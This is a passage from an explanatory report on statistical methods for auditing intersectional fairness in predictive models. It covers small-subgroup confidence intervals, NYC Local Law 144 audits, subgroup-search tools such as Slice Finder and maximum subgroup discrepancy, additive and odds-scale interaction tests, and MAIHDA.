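One subgroup of the Adult data shows why the switch matters. It contained two people, both girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The bell-curve method put their gap in favourable decisions between −20.4 and −19.2 points, a range only 1.2 points wide. The bootstrap gave the same range because both girls had the same outcome, so every resample was identical. The Bayesian range was −19.0 to +48.8 points, which better reflects how little can be learned from two people.

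Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits of each dataset and compared their test with a common rule that flags any gap over 10 points. For some small subgroups in COMPAS, the 10-point rule flagged a violation in about half the splits, depending on which people were in the test set, while their test gave the same result in every split. In a large Adult subgroup, the rule missed a gap that was small but statistically clear. The exact count at which their test switches to the bell curve made little difference above about 20. Over all splits of the Adult data, their test flagged 1,097 violations with the switch at 30 and 1,159 with the switch at 1, so using the bell curve on tiny counts added about 60.

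They also calculated the smallest disparity the test can detect. If 30% of all people get an unfavourable decision, the test flags a group of ten only when at least six of its members get one. If the overall share is 50%, at least nine must. If the share is 90%, even a group whose members all get unfavourable decisions needs 35 people to be flagged. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the region below such limits a "no-power zone".

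The Bayesian test's starting assumption needs changing before the test is used on error rates. It treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is reasonable for decisions that could go either way, but most models in use are wrong far less than half the time. If the overall error rate is 5%, the test flags a cell of ten people with two or more errors. A cell whose true error rate is also 5% has a 9% chance of being flagged, rather than the intended 2.5%. A starting assumption centred on the model's overall error rate would reduce these false alarms, but would also bring back some of the smoothing that comes with pooling. The published algorithm also doesn't correct for testing many subgroups, so an auditor has to add a correction.

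### Who has to prove what

Some subgroups will be too small for any test, but the auditor still has to report something about them. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that what to report depends on who bears the burden of proof. They set a minimum acceptable accuracy, the same for every group, and propose two tests. In the "optimist" test, the auditor presumes the model is fair unless some group's accuracy is clearly below the minimum, while in the "pessimist" test, the auditor presumes it is unfair unless every group's accuracy is clearly above the minimum.

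Suppose the minimum accuracy is 80% and the model is right for 15 of the 20 people in a cell, or 75%. A 90% interval for its accuracy runs from about 59% to 91%. The optimist passes the model because its accuracy might be above 80%, and the pessimist fails it because its accuracy might be lower. If the model is right for 1,500 of 2,000 people, the interval is 73% to 77% and both fail it.

The optimist's test gives developers a reason not to collect data, since a group with no data can never fail. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on 18 datasets and found that the optimist's score generally rose as they added data. But they used the extra data for training as well as testing, so the models may have improved. Enlarging only the test set would not improve the model. For a system that can seriously harm people, the pessimist's test seems better, because it makes the developer rather than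 the group bear the consequences of missing data.

The pessimist's test still needs an exact interval. Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate both tests with the usual formula, which gives a margin of error of zero when the model is right about everyone in a group. If the model were right about the only person in a group, that group would pass with a certified accuracy of 100%, but the exact lower limit is 5%.

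### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to publish results for intersectional subgroups, whatever their size. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must calculate results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't have to calculate them by age.

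The law requires audits to measure selection rather than error, so a tool can have equal results across categories and still make more errors for some of them. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

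The city's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants in 14 cells. White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%. Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest, 41.2% (7 of 17). Their impact ratio is 0.789, just under the 0.8 that federal guidelines use as a warning sign in the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

An exact interval for 7 out of 17 runs from 18% to 67%, which puts the ratio anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.29. Even if these women's true selection rate equaled the 47.5% average for all applicants, a group of 17 would have a 39% chance of a ratio below 0.8 against the white men's rate. The city's rules don't require auditors to publish an interval, so the official table gives the ratio as 0.789 without showing how uncertain it is.

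The rules let an auditor exclude any category with less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios. The auditor has to justify this and still publish the category's size and selection rate. In the example, 2% is about 51 people, so an auditor could exclude three of the 14 cells, including the only one with a ratio below 0.8. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, for Black men. The example also leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race, more than three times the total in the three small cells.

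A percentage is the wrong basis for this rule, because precision depends on the number of people in a cell, not their share of applicants. An auditor could omit a cell of 1,900 people out of 100,000 applicants, even though 1,900 is plenty for a precise estimate, but would have to include a cell of four out of 200. A minimum count would work better, as would requiring a confidence interval for every ratio.

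The law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began that July 5, according to JD Supra. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city has done little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had received two complaints in two years.

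Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. The law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement across the agency's work, and its November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

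## Searching many overlapping subgroups

A dozen attributes can produce too many subgroups to read in a table. Němeček and colleagues counted 56,008,799 subgroups in Californian census records covering 138,554 people and 12 attributes, about 400 times as many subgroups as people. An auditor then needs a number that summarises the model's performance across subgroups and an algorithm that finds those where the model performs badly.

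### One number for many subgroups

The simplest summary is the worst-case error, the highest error rate in any subgroup. The table compares it with the worst-to-best difference and the worst-to-best ratio for some invented models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Younger men | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Older women | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Older men | 4% | 10% | 22% |
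| Worst-case error | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Worst-to-best difference | 9 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 10 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Each measure ranks a different model first. Model A has the lowest error rate in every subgroup, yet it comes last on both the difference and the ratio. The ratio ranks Model C first, even though its error rate is the highest in every subgroup. An auditor comparing models should therefore start with worst-case error and use the other two measures to decide what to investigate.

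Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, proposed the ratio as a general measure, though they divide the lowest rate by the highest, so that 1 means equality. They applied it to a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The false negative rate, the share of students who passed but were predicted to fail, was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men. But it was higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%). The highest rate was 6.5%, for Black men, and the lowest was 0.24%, for Asian women. The ratio was therefore 0.036, which means the highest rate was 27 times the lowest.

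The worst-to-best ratio of 27 is fragile because it may depend on a single error. The unrounded error rate for Asian women matches one error among 417 people. If there was only one, a second would have cut the ratio to 17 and made white women the group with the lowest error rate. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares error rates or rates of correct predictions. The model correctly predicted success for 93.5% of the Black men who passed and 99.8% of the Asian women who passed, a ratio of 0.94, which looks close to equal.

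Differential fairness, a measure by Foulds and colleagues, has the same weakness. It asks for the smallest ε such that, for every pair of subgroups G and G′,

e^(−ε) ≤ m(G) / m(G′) ≤ e^ε,

where m is a rate such as accuracy. This makes ε the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups. In the bar exam example, it is 3.3 for false negatives and 0.07 for correct predictions of success. Foulds and colleagues steady the estimates for small subgroups with a prior, which works like adding a few imaginary cases to each. With many attributes, most subgroups are so small that the result depends mainly on the prior, an objection that Němeček and colleagues repeat.

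### Weighting a gap by size

With any of these measures, a subgroup of two people can determine the result of the whole audit. Kearns and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each gap by the size of the group:

violation = share of people in the subgroup × |subgroup's error rate − overall error rate|.

For false positives, the share counts only people in the subgroup whose true answer is "no", and the gap is between false positive rates. A model passes if no subgroup's violation exceeds a limit the auditor chooses.

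Because of the weighting, a small group can have a large gap but only a small violation. A group with 1% of the people and a gap of 30 percentage points has a violation of 0.003, and so does a group with 30% of the people and a gap of 1 point. Among 100,000 people, each group would have 300 more errors than the overall rate would produce, but those extra errors would be spread over 1,000 people in the first group and 30,000 in the second.

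Kearns and colleagues let the auditor choose the type of rule that defines a subgroup. It can be a combination of attributes, such as "female and over 65", or a linear rule, which adds up weighted attributes and includes everyone whose total is above zero. For example, the rule 0.1 × age + 2 × (1 if female) − 8 > 0 selects women over 60 and men over 80. Linear rules don't need age bins, but the groups they define can be hard to describe, and a linear rule that uses only age in years can't select only middle-aged people.

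### An audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 2,000 people, half of whom have a true answer of "no". The table shows how many of those 1,000 the model wrongly marks "yes".

| True "no" cases | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 of 400 (15%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
| Men | 75 of 400 (19%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Both sexes | 135 of 800 (17%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

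The overall false positive rate is 20%. The auditor gives each false positive a score of 0.8 and each correct "no" a score of −0.2, so the scores of all 1,000 people add up to zero. A subgroup's violation is the absolute value of its total score divided by 2,000, the number of people tested. Older women have a total of 50 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = 30 and a violation of 0.015. Multiplying their share of the people tested (5%) by their gap (30 points) gives the same answer. The violation is 0.0125 for everyone aged 65 and over and 0.005 for all women, so older women are the worst subgroup.

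Two yes-or-no attributes make only eight subgroups, which the auditor can check by hand. Eighteen make more than 387 million, because a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute. The scores let the auditor treat the search as a prediction problem and look for a rule that includes people with positive scores and leaves out people with negative ones.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing even when no rule of that type predicts perfectly. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no algorithm can do this quickly on every dataset, even for simple combinations of attributes. Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data, since the number of people needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. However, ordinary learning algorithms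 often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and the equivalence means an auditor can use any of them to search for subgroups.

Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to predict each person's score from the protected attributes, and they put everyone with a predicted score above zero into the subgroup. They then run it again with the signs reversed to look for groups with unusually few errors.

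In the example, the regression predicts a false positive rate of 34.5% for older women, 30.5% for older men, and below 20% for both younger groups. It therefore selects everyone aged 65 and over, a group with a violation of 0.0125, and misses the larger violation for older women. It also puts older men in the harmed group, although their actual false positive rate is below average. The regression can't fit the table because it can only add the effect of sex to the effect of age. Giving it an extra attribute for "female and 65 or over" solves the problem here.

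The method does even worse on the two tables that introduced the checkerboard pattern, where women, men, Black people and white people all had an error rate of 10%. The regression predicts 10% for everyone, so it finds no subgroup with a higher error rate. An auditor who uses it on the raw attributes can miss the pattern that Kearns and colleagues warned about.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, acknowledge that a violation found this way is only a lower limit on the true maximum. As a check, they took a model that predicts which of 1,994 American communities have high violent crime and tried 400 linear rules based on the percentages of white and Black residents. The largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the rules gave a violation above 0.02. The model wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many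 white residents and few Black ones. However, two attributes are an easy case, and trying every rule is impossible with 18 attributes.

They also audited models trained to have similar false positive rates across single-attribute groups. On every dataset except the law school one, these models had much larger subgroup violations than models trained to account for subgroups. The four datasets had only 396 to 2,053 cases each, and the violations were measured on the training data, so chance could explain part of them. Still, the results are good evidence that auditors need to search subgroups even when a developer has balanced each attribute separately.

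### Does weighting lower the standard for small groups?

Himmelreich and colleagues set three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. "Minimal justice" means the standard must not be lower for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones. "Consistent conceptualization" means a measure should apply one idea of fairness throughout, so a measure that calls for equality but lets a few people face severe discrimination fails. "Incentive compatibility" means nobody should be able to improve the result by collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

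They argue that existing measures fail in one of two ways. Measures based on raw rates become meaningless in small groups. Measures weighted by group size avoid this by holding the model to a lower standard for small groups. If the limit on violations is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the people can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about everyone in it and right about everyone else.

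Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that size-weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The violation is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group grows to 2%, the violation doubles to 0.014 unless the model improves. They tested this by gradually adding members of small groups to four datasets. The violation rose for every small group in two of the datasets and, at least initially, for nearly all small groups in the other two. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, the violation stayed level or tended to fall.

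That experiment's result was almost inevitable, because doubling a group's share increases its violation unless the gap shrinks by at least half. Auditors can easily avoid the incentive problem by taking the share from a census or from the system's actual users, since the original definition uses the group's share of the population, not of the dataset. They can then collect as much data on a group as they like without changing its weight.

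The objection that weighting lowers the standard is harder to answer. The best reply is that, without weighting, a search over millions of subgroups will nearly always pick out a handful of people whom the model happened to get wrong. Weighting removes these groups, and it also lets the auditor estimate the violations of all subgroups at once, with an accuracy that depends on the size of the whole test set.

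That is a good reason to discount small groups, but size-weighting discounts them more than the uncertainty requires. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on 10,000 people. A group of 100 with an error rate of 40% differs from everyone else by about 6 standard errors, while a group of 3,000 with an error rate of 11% differs by about 2. Both groups have a violation of 0.003, even though the evidence is overwhelming for the first gap and borderline for the second.

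It seems better to rank subgroups by the gap divided by its standard error, and to judge them all against the same maximum error rate. Himmelreich and colleagues propose tests that use this kind of absolute standard. However, the tests treat each person as a member of exactly one group, so they need more work before an auditor can use them on overlapping subgroups.

### Search tools and what they miss

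**Exhaustive search with a minimum size** checks every combination that includes enough people. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so once "women over 80 born in Kenya" falls below the minimum, the algorithm can skip every narrower version, which speeds up the search. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) takes the same approach as the subgroup-search tool DivExplorer. It reports each subgroup's share of the data, its "divergence" (the subgroup's rate minus the overall rate) and a t-value, which compares the divergence with its uncertainty. This method can find a checkerboard, but it misses every group below the minimum. A group can also pass the minimum and still have very few true "no" cases from which to estimate a false positive rate.

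**Slice Finder** starts with single attributes and adds conditions. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed it to report large, simple groups, which they call slices. A slice must have a significantly higher average loss, or penalty for errors, than everyone else. It must also reach a minimum effect size,

effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss outside it) / √(σ² + σ′²),

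where σ² and σ′² are the variances of individual losses inside and outside the slice. The tool limits false discoveries as it goes, and it doesn't report a slice if a simpler version of the same rule already qualifies.

That last condition suits a developer who wants a short list of problems, but it can hide intersectional subgroups from an audit. If each error counts as a loss of 1, Microsoft's results in *Gender Shades* give effect sizes of 0.33 for women, 0.50 for darker-skinned people and 0.60 for darker-skinned women. At a threshold of 0.3, Slice Finder would report women and darker-skinned people but not darker-skinned women, while at 0.55 it would report only darker-skinned women. Users can change the threshold with a slider, and an auditor should try several settings.

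Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree, which splits people by one attribute at a time. This can fail when the errors form a checkerboard pattern, because no first split separates the errors from the correct predictions.

***AutoSlicer*** (2022) limits its search by minimum slice size, number of attributes and p-value. It extends the slices with the smallest p-values first and skips any slice inside one it has already flagged. Like Slice Finder, it can therefore leave out darker-skinned women if it has already flagged women as a whole. It is also slow to reach a high-error combination whose attributes show no problem separately. SliceLine, another tool, ranks slices by a weighted mix of average error and size, so its results depend on the weights the user chooses.

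**Scan statistics** search for the group whose outcomes differ most from the model's predictions, as measured by a likelihood-based score. Zhang and Neill applied them to classifiers in 2016. A scan can combine several values of one attribute, such as two regions out of five, which the other tools would report as separate groups. But a scan for wrong probabilities won't detect differences in false positive rates, which can be wide even when the predicted probabilities are right in every group. Kearns and colleagues also object that considering all possible subgroups, as Zhang and Neill do, creates a severe multiple testing problem.

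All of these tools can return a long list of slightly different rules that describe mostly the same people. *Divisi* (2025) presents an interactive tool that maps how the subgroups overlap and lets the user re-rank and refine them. In a study with 13 practitioners, the tool helped them find surprising patterns. Its search is approximate, so it may miss the worst subgroup.

### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

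An auditor who needs to know that no worse subgroup exists can use an exact search. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare the make-up of two sets of people. For each combination of attributes S, they calculate its share of each set, and the measure is the largest difference:

MSD = max over S of |P₁(S) − P₂(S)|.

In the audit of 2,000 people, the first set could be the 200 false positives and the second set could be the 800 correct "no" answers. Older women make up 25% of the first set and 6.25% of the second, a discrepancy of 18.75 percentage points, and no other combination has a larger one.

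The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, a general method for problems with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include "female" in the rule. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no other combination scores higher. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes a Python toolkit for running this search and for testing whether the bias against one named subgroup stays within a tolerance.

Němeček and colleagues (2026) proved that maximum subgroup discrepancy and the size-weighted measure always pick the same worst subgroup. For a model's decisions, the discrepancy equals the size-weighted measure divided by P(yes) × P(no), which is the same for every subgroup. Among the 1,000 true "no" cases in the example, older women are 10% of the people and have a gap of 30 points, so their size-weighted measure is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and their discrepancy is 0.03 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.1875. Maximum subgroup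 discrepancy therefore discounts small groups as heavily as size-weighting does, and the first objection of Himmelreich and colleagues applies to it too.

They also compared their solver with GerryFair, the software that Kearns and colleagues published, on samples of 50,000 people from five census datasets. With the same kind of linear rules, the solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger violations, even when it ran for only five minutes. GerryFair could therefore pass a model that has a violation above the limit. The solver didn't finish searching the linear rules in nearly three hours, so there may be even worse subgroups. For subgroups defined by combinations of attributes, it proved that it had found the worst one.

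A proof about the sample isn't a proof about the population. The 2025 paper gives a guarantee that covers every combination at once. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 × √((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N),

where d is the number of yes-or-no attributes and N is the size of the smaller set. The number of people needed grows only in proportion to d, whereas for many other distance measures it grows exponentially. But the margin is wide. With ten attributes, 10,000 people in each set and 95% confidence, it is 14 percentage points. In an error audit, the smaller set usually contains the errors, and with 500 errors the margin is 62 points, which is no use to anyone. The formula covers the worst case, and most estimates will be much closer than that, but an auditor shouldn't treat a low measured value as a certificate.

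### When to stop dividing

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) object in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that nobody has said where the division into subgroups should end. They also see too little moral justification for checking only the broad groups and ignoring their intersections.

Statistics can show when subgroups have become too small to be informative, though it can't settle which combinations matter morally. Before the search, the auditor should decide on the smallest gap worth finding and calculate how many people are needed to detect it. For example, detecting a gap between error rates of 5% and 10% takes a subgroup of about 185 people, so splitting a subgroup of 300 in half leaves two groups of 150 that can reliably reveal only a larger gap.

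Limiting the number of attributes in a rule also helps. Twelve yes-or-no attributes make 531,440 subgroups, but only 2,048 of them use three attributes or fewer. A search with this limit will miss a problem that appears only when four attributes combine, though in most datasets such groups are too small to judge.

Complaints from users, or a known reason for the model to fail, can justify going further for one combination. The auditor then needs to recruit more people from that group.

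### Confirming a discovery

Chance inflates the worst result of a subgroup search, as it does with separate cells. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% for everyone, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 people with ten yes-or-no attributes, each split evenly and unrelated to the others. Combining three attributes at a time gives 960 subgroups of about 125 people each. The worst subgroup will typically have an observed error rate of around 19%.

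As with age bins chosen from the data, the remedy is to search for high-error subgroups in one half of the people and measure their error rates in the other half. A fresh sample is better, because the auditor can recruit extra people from the suspected subgroups. Splitting also allows a much milder correction for multiple testing. With a Bonferroni correction, testing all 960 subgroups on the same data requires a p-value below about 0.00005 for each. If the auditor tests only the five worst subgroups from the first half on the second, the threshold is 0.01.

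If the dataset is too small to split, the auditor can use a shuffling test similar to the one for generalized demographic parity, but shuffle the errors among people and repeat the whole search each time. People keep their attributes, so the overlap between subgroups stays the same. To count as a real discovery, a subgroup's score should be more extreme than the worst subgroup's score in at least 95% of the shuffled runs. Even then, the auditor needs new data to estimate the true size of the gap.

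## Testing whether a combination is worse than its parts

A subgroup can have the highest error rate just because each of its attributes raises the rate separately. If a model makes more errors on women than on men, and more on old people than on young people, its error rate will probably be highest for old women even if the combination has no additional effect. To test for an additional effect, an auditor has to compare the subgroup's error rate with the rate predicted from its attributes separately.

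### The additive prediction

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for young men, 8% for young women and 9% for old men. Being a woman adds 3 percentage points and being old adds 4, so the additive prediction for old women is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12%. For any two yes-or-no attributes, the formula is

prediction = rate with only the first attribute + rate with only the second − rate with neither.

The interaction is the observed rate minus this prediction. If the observed error rate for old women is 12%, the interaction is zero, even though they have the worst results in the table.

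The rates that Buolamwini and Gebru published for gender classifiers are enough to do this calculation for darker-skinned women.

| | IBM | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker men | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter women | 7.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter men | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Additive prediction for darker women | 18.8% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Observed rate for darker women | 34.7% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
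| Interaction, in percentage points | 15.9 | 13.1 | 28.6 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 9 to 23 | 7 to 19 | 22 to 35 |

All three products did much worse on darker-skinned women than the additive prediction.

The intervals are wide because the interaction estimate combines the uncertainty of four cells. If the true error rate is 5% in three cells and 10% in the fourth, an auditor needs about 730 people in each cell for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. For the same chance of detecting a gap of that size between two groups, the auditor needs 435 people in each group.

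An auditor also can't tell from a table with only four cells which cell is unusual. The same 15.9 points could mean that IBM's product was unexpectedly bad on darker women or unexpectedly good on darker men. To decide between these, the auditor needs outside information, such as more attributes or a baseline that doesn't depend on either attribute.

### When odds multiply instead

The additive prediction assumes that an attribute adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's error rate. Another common assumption is that it multiplies everyone's odds of error by the same factor, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for an error rate p. The predicted odds for darker women are then

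odds for darker men × odds for lighter women / odds for lighter men.

For IBM, this is 0.136 × 0.076 / 0.003, or about 3.5, which corresponds to an error rate of about 78%. The observed rate of 34.7% is far below that, so the interaction changes sign. Darker skin multiplied men's odds of error by about 45 but women's by only about 7. (Multiplying the error rates themselves would predict 284%, which is why statisticians use odds.)

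IBM's figure depends on a single error among about 385 lighter men. A second error would have lowered the odds-scale prediction to about 66% but changed the additive prediction by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A rough 95% interval for the interaction on the odds scale just includes no interaction.

The formula divides by zero for Microsoft's classifier because it made no errors on lighter-skinned men. A standard fix is to add half an error and half a correct answer to every cell, which gives a prediction of 49%. Adding one of each instead gives 35%. When an arbitrary constant changes the prediction that much, the auditor should report that the odds comparison can't be made.

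Face++ is the clearest example of a combination that is worse than its parts. The prediction on the odds scale is about 5%, close to the additive prediction, and the observed rate of 34.5% is far above both. NIST's false match rates for Nigerian faces, from the Innovatrics algorithm described earlier, show a similar pattern for age and sex. Adding the separate effects predicts about 1 false match in 400 comparisons between women over 65, and multiplying them predicts about 1 in 180. The actual rate was 1 in 72.

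The additive scale is usually the right one for describing harm, because percentage points translate directly into numbers of people. The odds scale can be better for investigating a mechanism, since many classifiers turn a continuous score into a label at a threshold. Suppose darker skin and being a woman each shift the score by the same amount towards the wrong answer. If lighter-skinned men's scores are far from the threshold, one shift may cause few errors while both together cause many. The error rates will then show a positive additive interaction, even though the two shifts only add up in the score.

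Auditors should therefore choose the main scale before seeing the results and publish the counts for all four cells, so readers can try the other scale. An interaction that appears on both scales is much stronger evidence that something specific to the combination is going wrong.

### A common rule that finds interactions everywhere

Many audits of language models skip the prediction and use the simpler rule that a bias is intersectional if a combination does worse than each of its attributes alone. In the example of old women, the bias would count as intersectional under this rule, although the interaction is exactly zero.

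In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often the rule goes wrong. They had language models rate fictional people on questionnaires about personality, anxiety and depression. Each rating is a profile of several numbers, and the rule uses the distance between a group's average profile and the average for everyone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. By Pythagoras, a Muslim woman is then 5 points from the starting point, which is further than either label takes her alone. The rule flags her even though the combination adds nothing beyond the two separate effects.

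To count false alarms, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets from the models' real answers. They kept the effect of every attribute and removed all interactions, so any flagged subgroup was a false alarm. Each dataset had 738 subgroups, each defined by a pair of attributes such as "woman and Muslim". The common rule, combined with a significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset and at least one in every dataset. Their own additive test flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset.

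Most of the false alarms came from the significance test's null hypothesis, the assumption a test tries to reject. The usual test shuffles identity labels among people, which removes both the interactions and the separate effects of each attribute. It therefore tests whether identity matters at all. Shuffling the labels is fine for checking whether a subgroup search has found anything, but it can't show that two attributes interact.

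The null hypothesis in the additive test is that a subgroup sits exactly at its additive prediction, however large the separate effects are. The test has four steps:

1. Fit a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and has no terms for combinations. Subtract its predictions from the answers to get what is left over, called the residuals.
2. Average the residuals within each subgroup. The length of this average is the subgroup's distance from its additive prediction.
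3. Make 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping the predictions and randomly reversing the signs of each person's residuals. An interaction pushes a subgroup's residuals in the same direction, so the reversals cancel it, while the separate effects stay. Refit the regression each time.
4. Rescale the distances so that large and small subgroups are comparable, and flag a subgroup only if it exceeds the largest value in at least 95% of the artificial datasets. This corrects for testing hundreds of subgroups.

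Using this null hypothesis cut the common rule's false alarms to 0.03 per dataset, but the rule missed most real interactions. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size, the repaired rule found 32% of them and the additive test found 84%. The rule can miss an interaction when two effects go in opposite directions, or when the combination changes an answer that neither attribute affects. The comparison somewhat favours the additive test, because the planted pattern copied interactions that the same test had found in real answers. But in a separate experiment, the repaired rule found none of the moderate interactions at a right angle to the subgroup's existing shift, while the additive test found 53%.

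### What the additive test found

Rahul and colleagues then audited 13 open language models using 10,000 fictional Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The additive test flagged 3.0% of the 738 subgroups on average, or 22 per model. The common rule with its usual significance test flagged 7.1%, or 52 per model. Only about nine subgroups were on both lists, so replacing the rule changes which subgroups an auditor investigates, as well as how many.

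The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation had the largest interactions in every model, and these were easy to detect but small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than their two labels predicted. The direction of the interactions also depended on the wording of the prompt, and only about half of all flagged subgroups were flagged again in a new sample of fictional people. A single flagged subgroup therefore needs further testing before it counts as a finding.

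The test also missed an interaction between caste and class because many combinations of the two had fewer than 50 people, the minimum for testing. Rahul and colleagues instead wrote four versions of the same person, changing Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor, both or neither, and keeping everything else fixed. This revealed the interaction in 12 of the 13 models. An auditor can use the same method on any system that reads text or records, and it needs far fewer people because each person is compared with altered versions of themselves.

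Rounded answers are a more serious limitation. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2, each of two labels adds 0.2, and the questionnaire accepts only whole numbers. Either label alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The recorded answers then show an interaction that isn't in the underlying ratings. On rounded synthetic data, the additive test raised a false alarm in 40% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. Excluding subgroups where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction, a step that wasn't in the study's registered plan, lowered this to 20%.

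This matters for error audits because recording each prediction as right or wrong is an extreme form of rounding. Reversing signs also assumes that residuals are as likely to be positive as negative. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, most people have a residual near −0.05 and a few have one near 0.95. The test still worked under some violations of this assumption in questionnaire answers, but rare errors are probably a harder case. It seems safer to simulate errors directly, by randomly giving each person an error with the probability that the additive model predicts and refitting the additive model after each simulation.

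### Multilevel models from epidemiology

Health researchers distinguish interactions from separate effects using multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* covers continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor can use whether the model erred as the outcome.

The analyst first fits a model that contains only the cells. This gives the share of all the variation between people that lies between cells rather than within them. The analyst then adds the separate effects of each attribute. For errors, the second model is

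log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + effect of each attribute + u,

where p is the error rate in a cell and u is that cell's interaction. If the variation between cells almost disappears in the second model, the separate effects explain nearly all of it.

*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, for example, found that cells accounted for 23.2% of the individual differences in whether people had a primary care provider. Age alone explained 48.4% of the variation between cells, immigration status 17.8%, and income, race and gender about 5% or 6% each. Each attribute was added on its own, so these percentages needn't sum to the share that all five explain together.

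MAIHDA suits large tables. Ordinary regression needs a separate term for every combination, which becomes unworkable with many attributes. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* describes MAIHDA as valid even with more than 100 cells. MAIHDA assumes that interactions scatter around zero and pulls its interaction estimates for small cells towards zero, so, like structured regression, it can hide a real interaction in a small cell.

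The formula above also uses odds, so *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism*, a British study, describes the interactions it looks for as multiplicative. An auditor who applied this version to IBM's results would compare the 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women with an expected rate closer to 78% than to 18.8%, and might conclude that they did better than expected even though they had the most errors. The auditor can avoid this problem by converting the fitted odds back to error rates and calculating the interaction from those.

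Researchers also disagree about what a MAIHDA interaction means. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes how Lizotte and colleagues disputed whether the models reveal intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues called those concerns unfounded. The paper mostly supports the method but recommends interpreting its results carefully.

Rahul and colleagues compared MAIHDA with their own additive test on 30 rounded datasets. When they planted no interactions, MAIHDA raised at least one false alarm in 96.7% of the datasets. When they planted some, MAIHDA found 76% of them and the additive test found 78%, but only 28% of MAIHDA's flags were correct, compared with 72% of the additive test's. MAIHDA isn't designed to limit the chance of even one false alarm across hundreds of cells, so it was likely to do worse here. It's a poor way to decide which cells to flag, though it's still good for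 measuring how much of the variation in errors the separate attributes explain.

### Black men and résumé screening

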